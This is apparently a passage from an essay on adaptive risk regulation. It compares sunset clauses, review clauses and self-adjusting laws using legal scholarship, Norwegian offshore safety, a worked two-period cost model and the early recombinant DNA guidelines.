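Firms also value rules that stay the same. A company that builds a plant to meet one standard may lose money if the standard changes, and McCray and colleagues suggest that some firms would rather have a poor rule than a changing one. Officials they interviewed worried about looking inconsistent and about spending a limited budget on old rules when new ones were waiting. Oye adds that firms expect revisions to make rules stricter, while regulators fear that admitting doubt will encourage demands for deregulation.

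Keeping rules stable also has drawbacks. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), gives the example of cast metal parts. Regulators required extra metal in them because nobody fully understood casting. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains.

Craig and Ruhl have drafted a model statute that would create a separate legal track for adaptive decisions. An agency would first have to show, through an ordinary public rulemaking, that its problem suits the method. Opponents would have 90 days to challenge that choice. The agency would then write a plan stating its goals, what it will monitor and the standards for judging progress. The public could comment on the plan and challenge it in court.

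While the plan was in force, usually for one to five years, the agency could make the adjustments the plan allowed without facing a new lawsuit each time. It would report publicly on the results. At the end of the period, it would evaluate them and write the next plan, which the public and the courts could again review. Courts could step in earlier only in an emergency, and the challenger would carry a heavy burden of proof.

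This division is sensible because it gives firms a few years of relative certainty and limits disputes to known dates. Those disputes would be no milder, since a plan that governs several years of adjustments is well worth suing over. The public would also have to trust the agency between reviews, and some environmental groups already see adaptive management as a cover for unchecked discretion. Craig and Ruhl offered a draft and did not report any use of it.

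### Capture and the Norwegian offshore regime

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Adaptive rules may be more exposed to it, because each revision is a new chance to lobby and much of the evidence comes from the firms. Regulators traditionally worried that firms knew more about a danger than they admitted, but Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015) argue in *Regulation under Uncertainty* that firms may not know the dangers of a new technology either, so the regulator has to get them to investigate.

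In the early 1970s, Norway prescribed how offshore oil equipment should be designed. It later specified what equipment must do to be safe and let companies choose the method. The Petroleum Safety Authority audits each company's safety system and points out weaknesses, but refuses to recommend or endorse solutions. Even a company that follows the official guidelines remains liable for accidents and must keep looking for safer methods.

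Safety practice can therefore change without a new rule, which avoids much of the slow procedure that American agencies struggle with. But companies have less legal certainty, because following the guidelines does not protect them from blame. The regulator also refuses to endorse solutions, which keeps it from having to defend any company's design. Strong unions also take part in the system, and workers may stop a job they think is immediately dangerous.

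Since 2001 the authority has also published yearly indicators of risk across the industry, and it adds to them as problems come to light. In 2006 a pilot survey of seven operators found that 18 per cent of production wells had a weakened safety barrier. The yearly report then began to rate wells from green to red.

When Sabel and colleagues wrote, no Norwegian rig had suffered a disaster since the *Alexander L. Kielland* capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. But they argue that this record makes the system look better than it was. Gas escaped from wells in 2004 and 2010, and in 2010 only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. The causes were strikingly similar, so neither the company nor the regulator had learned enough from the first leak. Sabel and colleagues blame the regulator's focus rather than regulatory capture. They think it dealt too much with individual operators, when many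 of the risks arose between operators and their contractors, and concentrated too much on minor injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

The industry's trade association has tried to fill the gap by pooling reports of accidents and near misses. A study of 33 gas leaks between 2008 and 2012 found that 60 per cent began with manual work on equipment and 20 per cent with equipment failure. Most of the faulty manual work resulted from errors in preparation, such as using an out-of-date drawing. The association based common guidelines on the findings, but when Sabel and colleagues wrote, companies could still choose whether to share their reports and whether to act on those of other companies.

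### Paying for the evidence

Legislatures can order monitoring and then fail to fund it. The IRGC report calls research the weaker part of many adaptive systems, even the EPA's. An established programme can also lose its funding. Panels once updated human nutrition guidelines about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995, and each review since then has had to find its own sponsors. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors, two of them Canadian.

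Craig and Ruhl's statute would require monitoring, but they acknowledge that funding is a separate obstacle. One alternative is to make the regulated firms pay. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require drug companies to carry out further safety studies after a medicine goes on sale. These studies don't depend on the agency's research budget, but the company running them has the most to lose from a bad result.

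## What does a sunset clause add?

Under a sunset clause, a law's supporters must win a second vote to keep it. With an expiry date, for example, the FDA's 1976 judgement on trans fats would have lapsed unless somebody renewed it. A legislature can already repeal a permanent law whenever it likes, so the clause changes only what happens if nobody acts.

Defaults matter because passing a law is difficult. In the United States, a bill normally needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Suppose the House and the president have turned against a law, but the Senate still favours it. The Senate can block repeal if the law is permanent, but if it is about to expire, the House or the president can block its renewal.

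*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts a debate in the first Congress over whether import duties should have an expiry date. Some members thought one unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the duties. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal, and James Madison's proposal for an expiry date won. The Constitution also limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would make Congress debate the need for an army and vote on it publicly.

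### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Gersen argues that lawmakers should usually prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk. One might object that two votes take more political effort than one, but he shows that this need not be true. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and the effort of renewing it falls in the future, which politicians discount. Let P be the effort of passing a permanent law, T the effort of passing a temporary one, and R the effort of renewing it k years later. If legislators count each year's delay as shrinking a cost to a fraction δ of its size, the temporary law takes less effort when

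T + δ^k × R < P

Suppose that P is 100, T and R are each 70, and δ is 0.9. The total for the temporary law is about 111 if it is renewed after five years and about 94 if it is renewed after ten. These totals leave out the effort of defending a law between votes, which is often lower for a temporary law because opponents can wait for it to end. Gersen concludes that neither kind of law always takes more effort.

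He thinks the main benefit is information. A legislature that decides in two stages knows at least as much at the second stage as at the first. Venture capitalists use the same method when they fund a new company in instalments and keep the right to stop. A second vote is most useful when the first decision was probably wrong. If the first decision was probably right, the vote wastes effort and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

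New risks fit this description well. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, so after a vivid disaster they often overestimate the chance of another and demand action. Legislators may be unable to resist that demand, and may be wrong to if the danger is real. A temporary law lets them act at once and put off a long-term commitment until the fear has faded and the evidence has improved. The law professor Roberta Romano has also applied this argument to financial statutes.

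Gersen also expected repeated votes to make lobbyists more honest, because legislators could punish a group that had misled them the first time. But he admitted that legislators might examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary, in which case better information later might not help much.

### Kysar's reply

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that lawmakers should normally prefer laws with no end date, because Congress can amend them when it learns something new. Kysar's example is the ban on HIV-positive foreign travellers, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008 to reflect the scientific consensus. But the ban lasted fifteen years, so the example supports her argument less than she suggests. A five-year sunset clause would have required the ban's supporters to defend it in 1998.

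Kysar also doubts that legislators would use better information if they had it. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than the general public, so they tend to dominate each renewal. Her main example is the "extenders", tax breaks that Congress has repeatedly renewed for short periods since the 1970s. Congress extended 30 of the 41 that were due to expire in 2007, and the other 11 either expired or became permanent. Only five of the 21 due to expire in 2008 did so.

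These renewals suit both politicians and lobbyists. When a staff member asked why Congress did not make the extenders permanent, one member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" One lobbyist described promising to fight for a permanent tax break for a client, settling for one more year, and keeping the client as a result.

An expiry date can also distort the evidence. Taxpayers rush to use a tax cut that may soon end, so officials see a larger response than a permanent cut would produce. But if a temporary environmental rule is expensive to comply with and firms expect it to lapse, they may do as little as possible, and officials will underestimate what a permanent rule could achieve.

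Kysar also disputes Gersen's account of new risks, because people can underreact to a danger as easily as they overreact. They are often reluctant to give up a familiar product to avoid an uncertain harm, and lawmakers fought for decades over lead, asbestos and cigarettes. When public demand for a rule is already too weak, an expiry date makes the rule even more fragile.

Uncertainty about renewal makes planning harder as well. General Electric warned investors in its 2007 annual report that the loss of one expiring tax provision would make it harder for American financial firms to compete abroad. Some programmes could hardly work with an end date. Few workers, for example, would rely on Social Security for retirement if it were due to end in ten years.

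Kysar relaxes her presumption for emergencies and experiments. Many newly recognised risks arrive as emergencies, so she is closer to Gersen than she first appears. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly. They seem to be right, because Congress gave many tax breaks an end date mainly to make them look cheaper in official budget estimates. The history of those tax breaks is therefore weak evidence about a clause that legislators adopt to learn.

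### What happened to three temporary laws

Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 and limited the ban to ten years to win over opponents. Some members proposed making it permanent, but Congress let it lapse in 2004, so its opponents never had to assemble a majority to repeal it. But *After the sunset*, a study of temporary legislation, argues that such laws can still affect people's behaviour after they expire.

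Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism, six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Because some members worried about civil liberties, about half of the act's powers were set to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a three-month extension, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006. The sunset clause produced the second debate that Gersen hoped for. The result is harder to interpret, because members may have found the powers useful or may have feared being blamed if they ended them and another attack followed.

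Terrorism insurance is a closer test of Gersen's theory because he examined what Congress heard before it voted. Early estimates put insurers' losses from the September 11 attacks at $30 billion to $60 billion, compared with about $19 billion for Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, said they would stop covering terrorism. The cost of insuring one stadium in New York State rose from $52,000 to $395,000. In late 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses with the industry for three years.

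By then the private market had begun to recover, so a permanent programme might have been a mistake, and the three-year limit gave Congress time to find out. In 2005 Congress renewed the programme but raised the level of losses needed to trigger federal help and set another expiry date.

The time limit did not make the industry more candid. Its witnesses told Congress that terrorism, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes, needed federal support. They did not emphasise that government had long helped to insure natural disasters, or that insurers had asked three earlier Congresses for a similar federal scheme for them. Gersen called this "something of an embarrassment" for that part of his theory and judged the overall record of temporary legislation here mixed.

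### Evidence from the states

American states have tried sunset clauses on a much larger scale. In 1976 a state legislature passed the first law setting expiry dates for government agencies, and by the early 1980s 35 states had similar laws. Supporters hoped to close agencies that had outlived their purpose or come to serve the industries they regulated. An agency or law typically comes up for renewal every four to twelve years (Baugus and Bose, *Sunset Legislation in the States*, 2015). Legislative staff or state auditors review it first and recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone.

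The early results were poor. According to a 1978 newspaper report that Kysar cites, Colorado spent $212,000 on reviews and saved $6,810 by closing three small agencies. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi observed that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which he guessed would have been repealed anyway. Most states eventually abandoned these broad schemes.

Texas kept its system and reports much better results. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) puts the savings since 1985 at $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar spent. The latest round produced 100 proposed changes to statutes and 106 instructions to managers, which suggests that Texas gains more by reforming agencies than by closing them. A review clause could have produced the same list, but agencies that were not at risk of expiring might have ignored it. The Mercatus Center, the research institute that published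 Baugus and Bose's study, describes sunset review as a bargaining tool for legislatures. The threat of expiry gives a legislature influence over agencies that otherwise answer mainly to the executive.

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* makes a far larger claim. Using about 60 years of state data, it associates adopting sunset provisions with a rise in real GDP per head of about 27 per cent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. It adds that the gains depend on credible design and enforcement.

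An effect of this size is very hard to believe. It would add about 2.4 percentage points to growth every year for a decade, which is more than the long-run growth rate of American GDP per head. The savings Texas reports come to roughly a dollar a year for each resident. Colorado's three small agencies cannot have been reducing the state's income by a quarter, even though better regulation could be worth much more to the economy than it saves the government.

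Timing is a more likely explanation for much of the association. Most of the states that adopted sunset laws did so within a few years of each other, so the laws' effect is hard to separate from everything else that affected those states' economies at the time. Legislatures keen on sunset laws may also have been cutting taxes or other regulations. The figure is therefore weak evidence that sunset clauses made people richer.

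Sunset clauses may also affect which laws pass, since sponsors often add them to reassure opponents. For a long time this belief rested on examples such as the assault weapons ban. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) surveyed American adults about bills, including some from the opposing party. When it was designed, no earlier study had prospectively tested whether a sunset clause changes people's support for a law. If it raises support, bad bills become easier to pass as well as good ones.

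### Designing a sunset clause

Ideally a law would expire when it began to do more harm than good, but nobody knows that date in advance. Greater uncertainty is a reason to set an earlier expiry date. However, a three-year law whose effects take five years to appear will come up for renewal before there is much to learn from it. Renewals also take up legislators' time. Gersen cites a study that found expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of committee chairs in Congress in 1992.

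In an emergency, legislators can tie the end of a law to the event. Kysar describes a proposal by the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman under which a president's emergency powers would lapse within two weeks unless a majority of both houses voted to continue them. Congress would then have to renew them every two months, each time by a larger majority. The rising threshold would make it steadily harder for a temporary power to become permanent by habit, though Kysar worries that the repeated votes would take up too much of Congress's time.

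A sunset clause by itself provides only a deadline, so the drafters must also decide who will review the law and what evidence must be ready. An agency has an interest in its own survival, which is a good reason to give the job to auditors or legislative staff. They will still need data collected while the law was in force. The EPA's reviews of fine particles were useful largely because Congress had paid for years of research beforehand.

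A good review is wasted if the legislature never votes on its recommendations. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed that the president send Congress recommendations for groups of agencies on a fixed timetable. If the relevant committees did not act within a year, the recommendations would go straight to a vote in each house. Congress debated general sunset review fiercely in those years but never passed it.

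The most important choice is what should expire, because it determines who has to win the second vote. When a government power expires, as in the PATRIOT Act, officials must make the case for keeping it. When an exemption expires, such as a tax break or the 1998 ban on state taxes on internet access, the firms that benefit must ask for its renewal. These firms are usually well organised and often succeed, as they have with the extenders. But when an obligation on firms expires, the people it protects must organise again to renew it, while the firms only have to prevent a vote.

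If Kysar is right about who organises best, exemptions for industry will tend to survive their expiry dates and protections for the public will tend to lapse. Legislators who want to avoid this should be quicker to put end dates on exemptions and official powers than on protections. Lobbyists will resist, just as interest groups got tax breaks exempted from a 1977 Senate bill that would have put a five-year limit on all federal programmes.

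### Laws that update themselves

Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, later proposed laws that adjust to outside conditions without a second vote, using criteria that the legislature sets at the start. Such laws rely on triggers and indexes. In the United States, Social Security payments and income tax brackets rise with inflation, and some unemployed people receive extra benefits when their state's unemployment rate reaches a set level. During the debate over the 2017 tax bill, lawmakers proposed shrinking its tax cuts automatically if the economy did not grow enough.

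Her definition excludes a tax cut that takes effect in stages on fixed dates, because its schedule does not depend on what happens in the meantime. It also excludes a law that lets officials apply a flexible standard to new facts, because the law itself stays the same.

Kysar prefers dynamic legislation to sunset clauses because it responds when conditions change, whereas a sunset date is often arbitrary. Kysar also argues that it gives lobbyists fewer openings, since nobody has to ask Congress for renewal, and gives legislators fewer chances to escape budget limits they set earlier.

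But such laws can be hard to design. They are easiest to design for tax and benefits, where the important quantities are already numbers, but even there people disagree about the best measure of inflation. Kysar also discusses a carbon tax that would rise faster if emissions exceeded their targets. To write it, Congress would have to agree on the targets, the dates for checking them and the size of each increase.

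Congress can also override a formula whose results it dislikes. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, once used a formula to adjust doctors' pay automatically and keep spending sustainable. Congress overrode the formula more often than not and repealed it in 2015.

The main drawback of dynamic legislation for a technology that resists forecasting is that it requires more foresight than a sunset clause. Lawmakers in 1908 could not have written a formula linking car taxes to air pollution, but they could have set an expiry date. Kysar suggests that legislators might give a self-adjusting law an end date as an experiment, so that they could assess how well the formula had worked.

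## When does each approach do best?

Whether a government should regulate early depends largely on which mistakes it could undo later. Two 1974 economics papers are the basis for this idea. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines activities that do lasting environmental damage, such as building on wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Their reasoning implies that an irreversible project should pass a stricter test than just comparing average costs and benefits.

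Suppose the road is worth 10 to the city, and the forest will turn out to be worth either nothing or 18, with equal odds. The forest's average value is 9, so building now yields an average gain of 1. If the city waits a year to learn the forest's value, it will build only if the forest is worth nothing. It then gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Waiting is worth 4 more than building now, so the city should wait unless the delay would lose it more than that.

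Economists call this advantage option value, or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry proved that even a planner who is not averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes will make irreversible decisions too often if she replaces each uncertain value with its average.

Waiting has this value only if someone will use the information. A city that will build the road next year whatever it learns gains nothing by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, notes that a delay counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later and makes a real decision about whether to do so.

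### Irreversible harm and irreversible regulation

If a technology may do permanent damage, option value seems to favour restricting it until people understand it, although regulation can be hard to reverse too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observed that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment, while pollution that stays in the air for decades is a reason to act now.

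In one of Pindyck's examples, stopping a factory's emissions costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify stopping them once each ton of accumulated pollutant did $16 of damage a year. The damage is already $20, so by that test, society should act now. But future damage is uncertain and might fall, leaving society with an expensive policy it didn't need. Allowing for this doubles the threshold to $32, so Pindyck's rule is to wait, even though only 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year. The threshold rises so much partly because the example allows only an all-or-nothing policy.

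The prospect of learning more can also be a reason to pollute less now. Pindyck cites a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which this is true when pollution is permanent and the policy has no unrecoverable costs. If some of the policy's costs are unrecoverable, the effect is ambiguous.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) describes precaution as buying an option. Regulators give something up now so that they can still prevent a serious loss if it proves likely, an approach he calls "act, then learn". In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), he had warned that irreversible harms may exist on all sides and that regulation itself can cause them.

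Politics can make it hard to reverse a decision to regulate early or to wait. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws passed in alarm at new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have protected established firms and left behind brittle rules that may never be repealed, even if they are unnecessary. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, describes how American agencies put off regulating fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars because they lacked information. Wansley argues that while agencies wait, a young industry consolidates and gains political power, which could make necessary rules impossible to pass.

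### A two-period illustration

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, used a simple two-period model to explain such choices. The model below is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers, and it compares three policies: an early permanent rule, waiting, and an early rule with a sunset clause. (Its T and k are unrelated to the T and k in Gersen's formula.)

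In a simple two-period model, a new technology is dangerous with probability p. A rule imposes a loss of c on society per period and prevents all harm. Without a rule, a dangerous technology does harm h per period and a safe one does none. The government must choose an approach before it knows whether the technology is dangerous. This becomes known between the periods, and with probability k the legislature then corrects the law, by repealing an unnecessary rule or by passing or renewing a necessary one. Otherwise the default applies. The second period lasts T times as long as the first.

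The expected losses are:

- **Early permanent rule:** c + T[pc + (1 − p)(1 − k)c]
- **Waiting:** ph + Tp[kc + (1 − k)h]
- **Early rule with a sunset clause:** c + Tp[kc + (1 − k)h]

Under the permanent rule, society bears the cost c in the first period. It bears c again in the second period unless the technology is safe and the legislature repeals the rule. If the government waits, society risks the harm h in the first period. In the second, if the technology is dangerous, society bears c if the legislature passes a rule and h if it does not. The sunset clause has the same cost as the permanent rule in the first period and the same cost as waiting in the second, because the law has expired and needs a new vote.

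The table uses p = 0.3, c = 1 and T = 5 throughout. A lower loss is better.

| Case | Early permanent rule | Waiting | Early rule with sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 4, k = 0.3 for all | 4.95 | 5.85 | 5.65 |
| h = 4, k = 0.8 for the sunset only | 4.95 | 5.85 | 3.4 |
| h = 4, k = 0.8 for all | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| h = 100, k = 0.8 for all | 3.2 | 61.2 | 32.2 |

When k is the same for all three policies, the sunset clause never does better than both of the others. Waiting loses ph − c more than the sunset clause, which loses T(1 − k)(ph − c) more than the permanent rule. Both differences are positive when the expected harm, ph, exceeds the cost of the rule, c. In that case, the early rule is worth having, and it is safer to keep it as the default. Otherwise, the government would have done better to wait.

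A sunset clause can still be the best choice if it makes correction more likely. When h is 4 and a permanent rule has a k of 0.3, the clause does better if it raises k above about 0.46. When h is 100, it must raise k above 0.98 because letting a necessary rule lapse then does so much harm, so even an 80 per cent chance of renewal is far too low for a severe danger.

The quality of the review matters more than the expiry date, as the third row of the table shows. At k = 0.8, a permanent rule loses 3.2, slightly less than the 3.4 under a sunset clause. So a review clause is the better choice if legislators take it as seriously as a sunset clause, though the mixed record of the American states suggests that some agencies respond only to the threat of closure.

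A sunset clause can also win votes. If the legislature will not pass a permanent rule, the alternative to a sunset clause is to wait. In the last row, accepting the expiry date cuts the loss from 61.2 to 32.2, though a permanent rule would cut it to 3.2.

Adaptive governance corresponds roughly to an early permanent rule with a high k, so it does best when the expected harm exceeds the cost of the rule. Waiting does better when the expected harm is below that cost. Anticipatory governance can make waiting safer, because a government that has already studied the technology is more likely to act in time.

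### What the model leaves out

The sunset formula assumes that an unnecessary rule always expires, but legislatures often renew temporary laws as a matter of routine, as Congress did with its tax extenders. If legislators renew an unnecessary rule with probability r, the sunset clause loses a further T(1 − p)rc, or 3.5r with these numbers. Its advantage in the second row of the table disappears once r exceeds 0.44.

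The model also assumes that harm stops as soon as a rule takes effect. Suppose instead that a dangerous technology, once in use, goes on doing damage even after it is regulated. With h at 3 and k at 0.3, waiting now loses 5.4, the permanent rule 4.95 and the sunset clause only 4.6. The sunset clause does best here even though k is equal. The expected harm per period is just under the cost of a rule, so a permanent rule is not worth having. But a temporary rule prevents permanent damage while the government learns, which is the case for Sunstein's "act, then learn".

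In reality, k also depends on how people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines harms that appear only when people use a technology. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 per period and has a 40 per cent chance of doing damage of 3. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But there is a 60 per cent chance that it proves harmless and society can keep using it; otherwise, society can stop. If a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one today, the later gain is worth 0.54, which exceeds the initial loss, so trying the technology is worthwhile. Gans concludes that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

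Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude instead that gradual adoption is best. They assume that the danger becomes clear with time, however few people use the technology, and that some industries cannot give it up after a disaster. Gradual adoption leaves fewer industries trapped. They also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption, since the damage from misuse grows with its abilities.

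These assumptions can reverse the ranking in the model. If a ban prevents all learning, so that nobody ever repeals it, the permanent rule loses 6. A government that waits and learns from use, with k at 0.8, loses 3.6 when h is 4 but 61.2 when h is 100. Learning from use is therefore a good reason to wait when the likely mistakes are small, but not when they may be catastrophic.

A government can also choose something between a ban and free use. Wansley proposes a temporary ban during which the agency organises experiments, so that it can learn about the risk before the industry becomes entrenched. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. They prove that a cap on how fast the technology can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm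 privately learns. But the guarantee requires the regulator to start with odds that the technology is dangerous and to know how much harm it would do at each scale.

When a technology resists forecasting, nobody knows p or h. Officials can still calculate how high p would have to be to justify an early rule for a given h. At equal k, this threshold is c/h, which is 25 per cent when h is 4 and 1 per cent when h is 100. Deciding whether a danger is more likely than 1 per cent is easier than estimating its probability, but experts may still disagree about both the danger and the size of h. When they do, a robust policy may be safer than the one with the lowest expected loss.

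In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates such a threshold for AI. He considers a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long safety work delays development. In his scenario, the necessary safety research takes at least 17.2 months at an assumed rate of progress, and the schedule allows 30. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumed. Nobody has measured that productivity in terms of risk, which a regulator would need to do to know whether it could keep both promises.

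### Parson's knowledge and control conditions

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by Edward Parson, examines the same problem through past cases. It treats the two halves of the Collingridge dilemma, knowledge and control, as separate conditions. Knowledge includes how an activity causes harm, and control includes skills, administration, legal authority and political support. In the model, p and h stand for what a government knows, and k depends heavily on control.

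Parson groups past risks into three types that governments have managed fairly well and three that they have found much harder.

| Record | Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed well | New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Air pollution from burning fuel | Knowledge is good, and control usually catches up |
| Managed well | Precaution built into equipment and routines | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Knowledge is imperfect, but control is strong |
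| Managed well | Extreme risks from scientific research | Early gene splicing, particle colliders | Knowledge is very weak, but control is strong |
| Managed badly or with difficulty | Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog from cars, damage to the ozone layer | Discovery comes after the product is in wide use |
| Managed badly or with difficulty | Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Behaviour is hard to predict and to police |
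| Managed badly or with difficulty | Loosely defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | One name covers many activities with different risks |

Adaptive rules work best when the kind of harm is familiar. Chemists already know what a new engine's exhaust contains and what those substances do, even though the engine may work in an unfamiliar way. Regulators can therefore write a first rule early and tighten it as the number of engines grows. Parson admits that regulators usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road. He counts these cases as successes only because the environment has withstood the pollution long enough for controls to catch up.

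Collingridge considered nuclear power a prime example of his dilemma, so its success is surprising. Engineers could not calculate every path to an accident, so they added several layers of protection. Skilled organisations ran the few plants, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle. Parson puts the death toll from Chernobyl at about 35 people soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 from cancer, and cites an estimate of 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. He warns that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain serious problems. A permanent rule makes sense here because letting it expire by accident could do far more harm than keeping some unnecessary precautions.

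Risky research is easier to pause, because public bodies fund much of it and the scientists form a small, well-connected community. A temporary ban can give them time to assess the danger. Scientists used one for early gene splicing, and when Parson wrote, the United States had suspended funding for experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The gene-splicing and collider research went ahead without catastrophe, but Parson concedes that knowledge was so poor that the assessments may have been mostly ritual, and that humanity may simply have been lucky.

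Newly discovered harms leave little time to act. An industry already depended on CFC aerosol propellants by the time scientists found that they could destroy ozone. A government can prepare for such surprises by paying for monitoring and making its laws easy to change. A sunset clause would help only if the harm were discovered before legislators voted on whether to renew the law.

Anticipatory governance is better suited to harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, because its scenarios and public discussions deal with behaviour as well as machines. Parson himself recommends more speculative assessments, in which assessors ask, "how might people want to use this capability?" Such assessments can help officials consider a wider range of harms, but control is still difficult because it means policing what large numbers of people do.

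A rule that relies on the name of a loosely defined technology, such as "AI" or "nanotechnology", can cover harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Parson notes that researchers easily worked around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. An expiry date does not solve this problem, because a bad definition can cause harm long before the rule expires.

For severe risks that are poorly understood, Parson proposes regulating earlier and more broadly than the evidence strictly supports, with rules that can be loosened as well as tightened. He would also let technical bodies change what the law covers. This would raise k but move some decisions from elected legislators to experts. Parson's approach would also be a bad choice if, as Dickinson fears, the rules were never loosened.

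## Did early restrictions on genetic engineering work?

The early American restrictions on genetic engineering delayed research by two or three years at most, and the government lifted most of them within about six years. No known accident harmed the public in that time. But the danger the restrictions were meant to prevent turned out to be slight or absent, so the case is better evidence about how to loosen a rule than about how to prevent a catastrophe.

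The restrictions applied to recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources in a test tube. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks of recombinant DNA. The Academy formed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself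 inside bacteria.

The scientists who called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments were worried because the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, has strains that live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

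The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions. A few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes, still had to wait.

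The conference also allowed for the possibility that its risk ratings were wrong. It said protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as evidence came in, and it called the ratings "interim assignments" that might move up or down. It recommended yearly meetings to reassess the ratings and research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab.

### The 1976 guidelines

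The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
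| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports, and further barriers around them |

Each experiment with *E. coli* also needed a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the lab. The lowest level, EK1, allowed a standard laboratory strain called K-12. EK2 required a weakened version, for example one that depended on nutrients rarely found in nature. EK3 also required tests in animals to confirm that the strain was weakened. The two kinds of containment backed each other up, so if a cabinet broke, any bacteria that escaped would probably not survive.

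*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists six classes of experiment that the guidelines banned. They included making highly potent toxins, spreading drug resistance that could undermine medical treatment, and deliberately releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA.

### Who could change the guidelines, and how quickly they did

NIH promised to review the guidelines at least once a year, and its director could revise them with advice from a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. But nobody had written down a procedure for revising them. Donald Fredrickson, the director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months, yet stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

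The rules needed revision partly because the molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection. In June 1977 a group of these experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous microbe. Revising the rules took another 18 months. The committee published a new draft in September 1977, and NIH held a hearing in December. NIH's parent department then examined the draft closely, published another version in July 1978, and held its own hearing.

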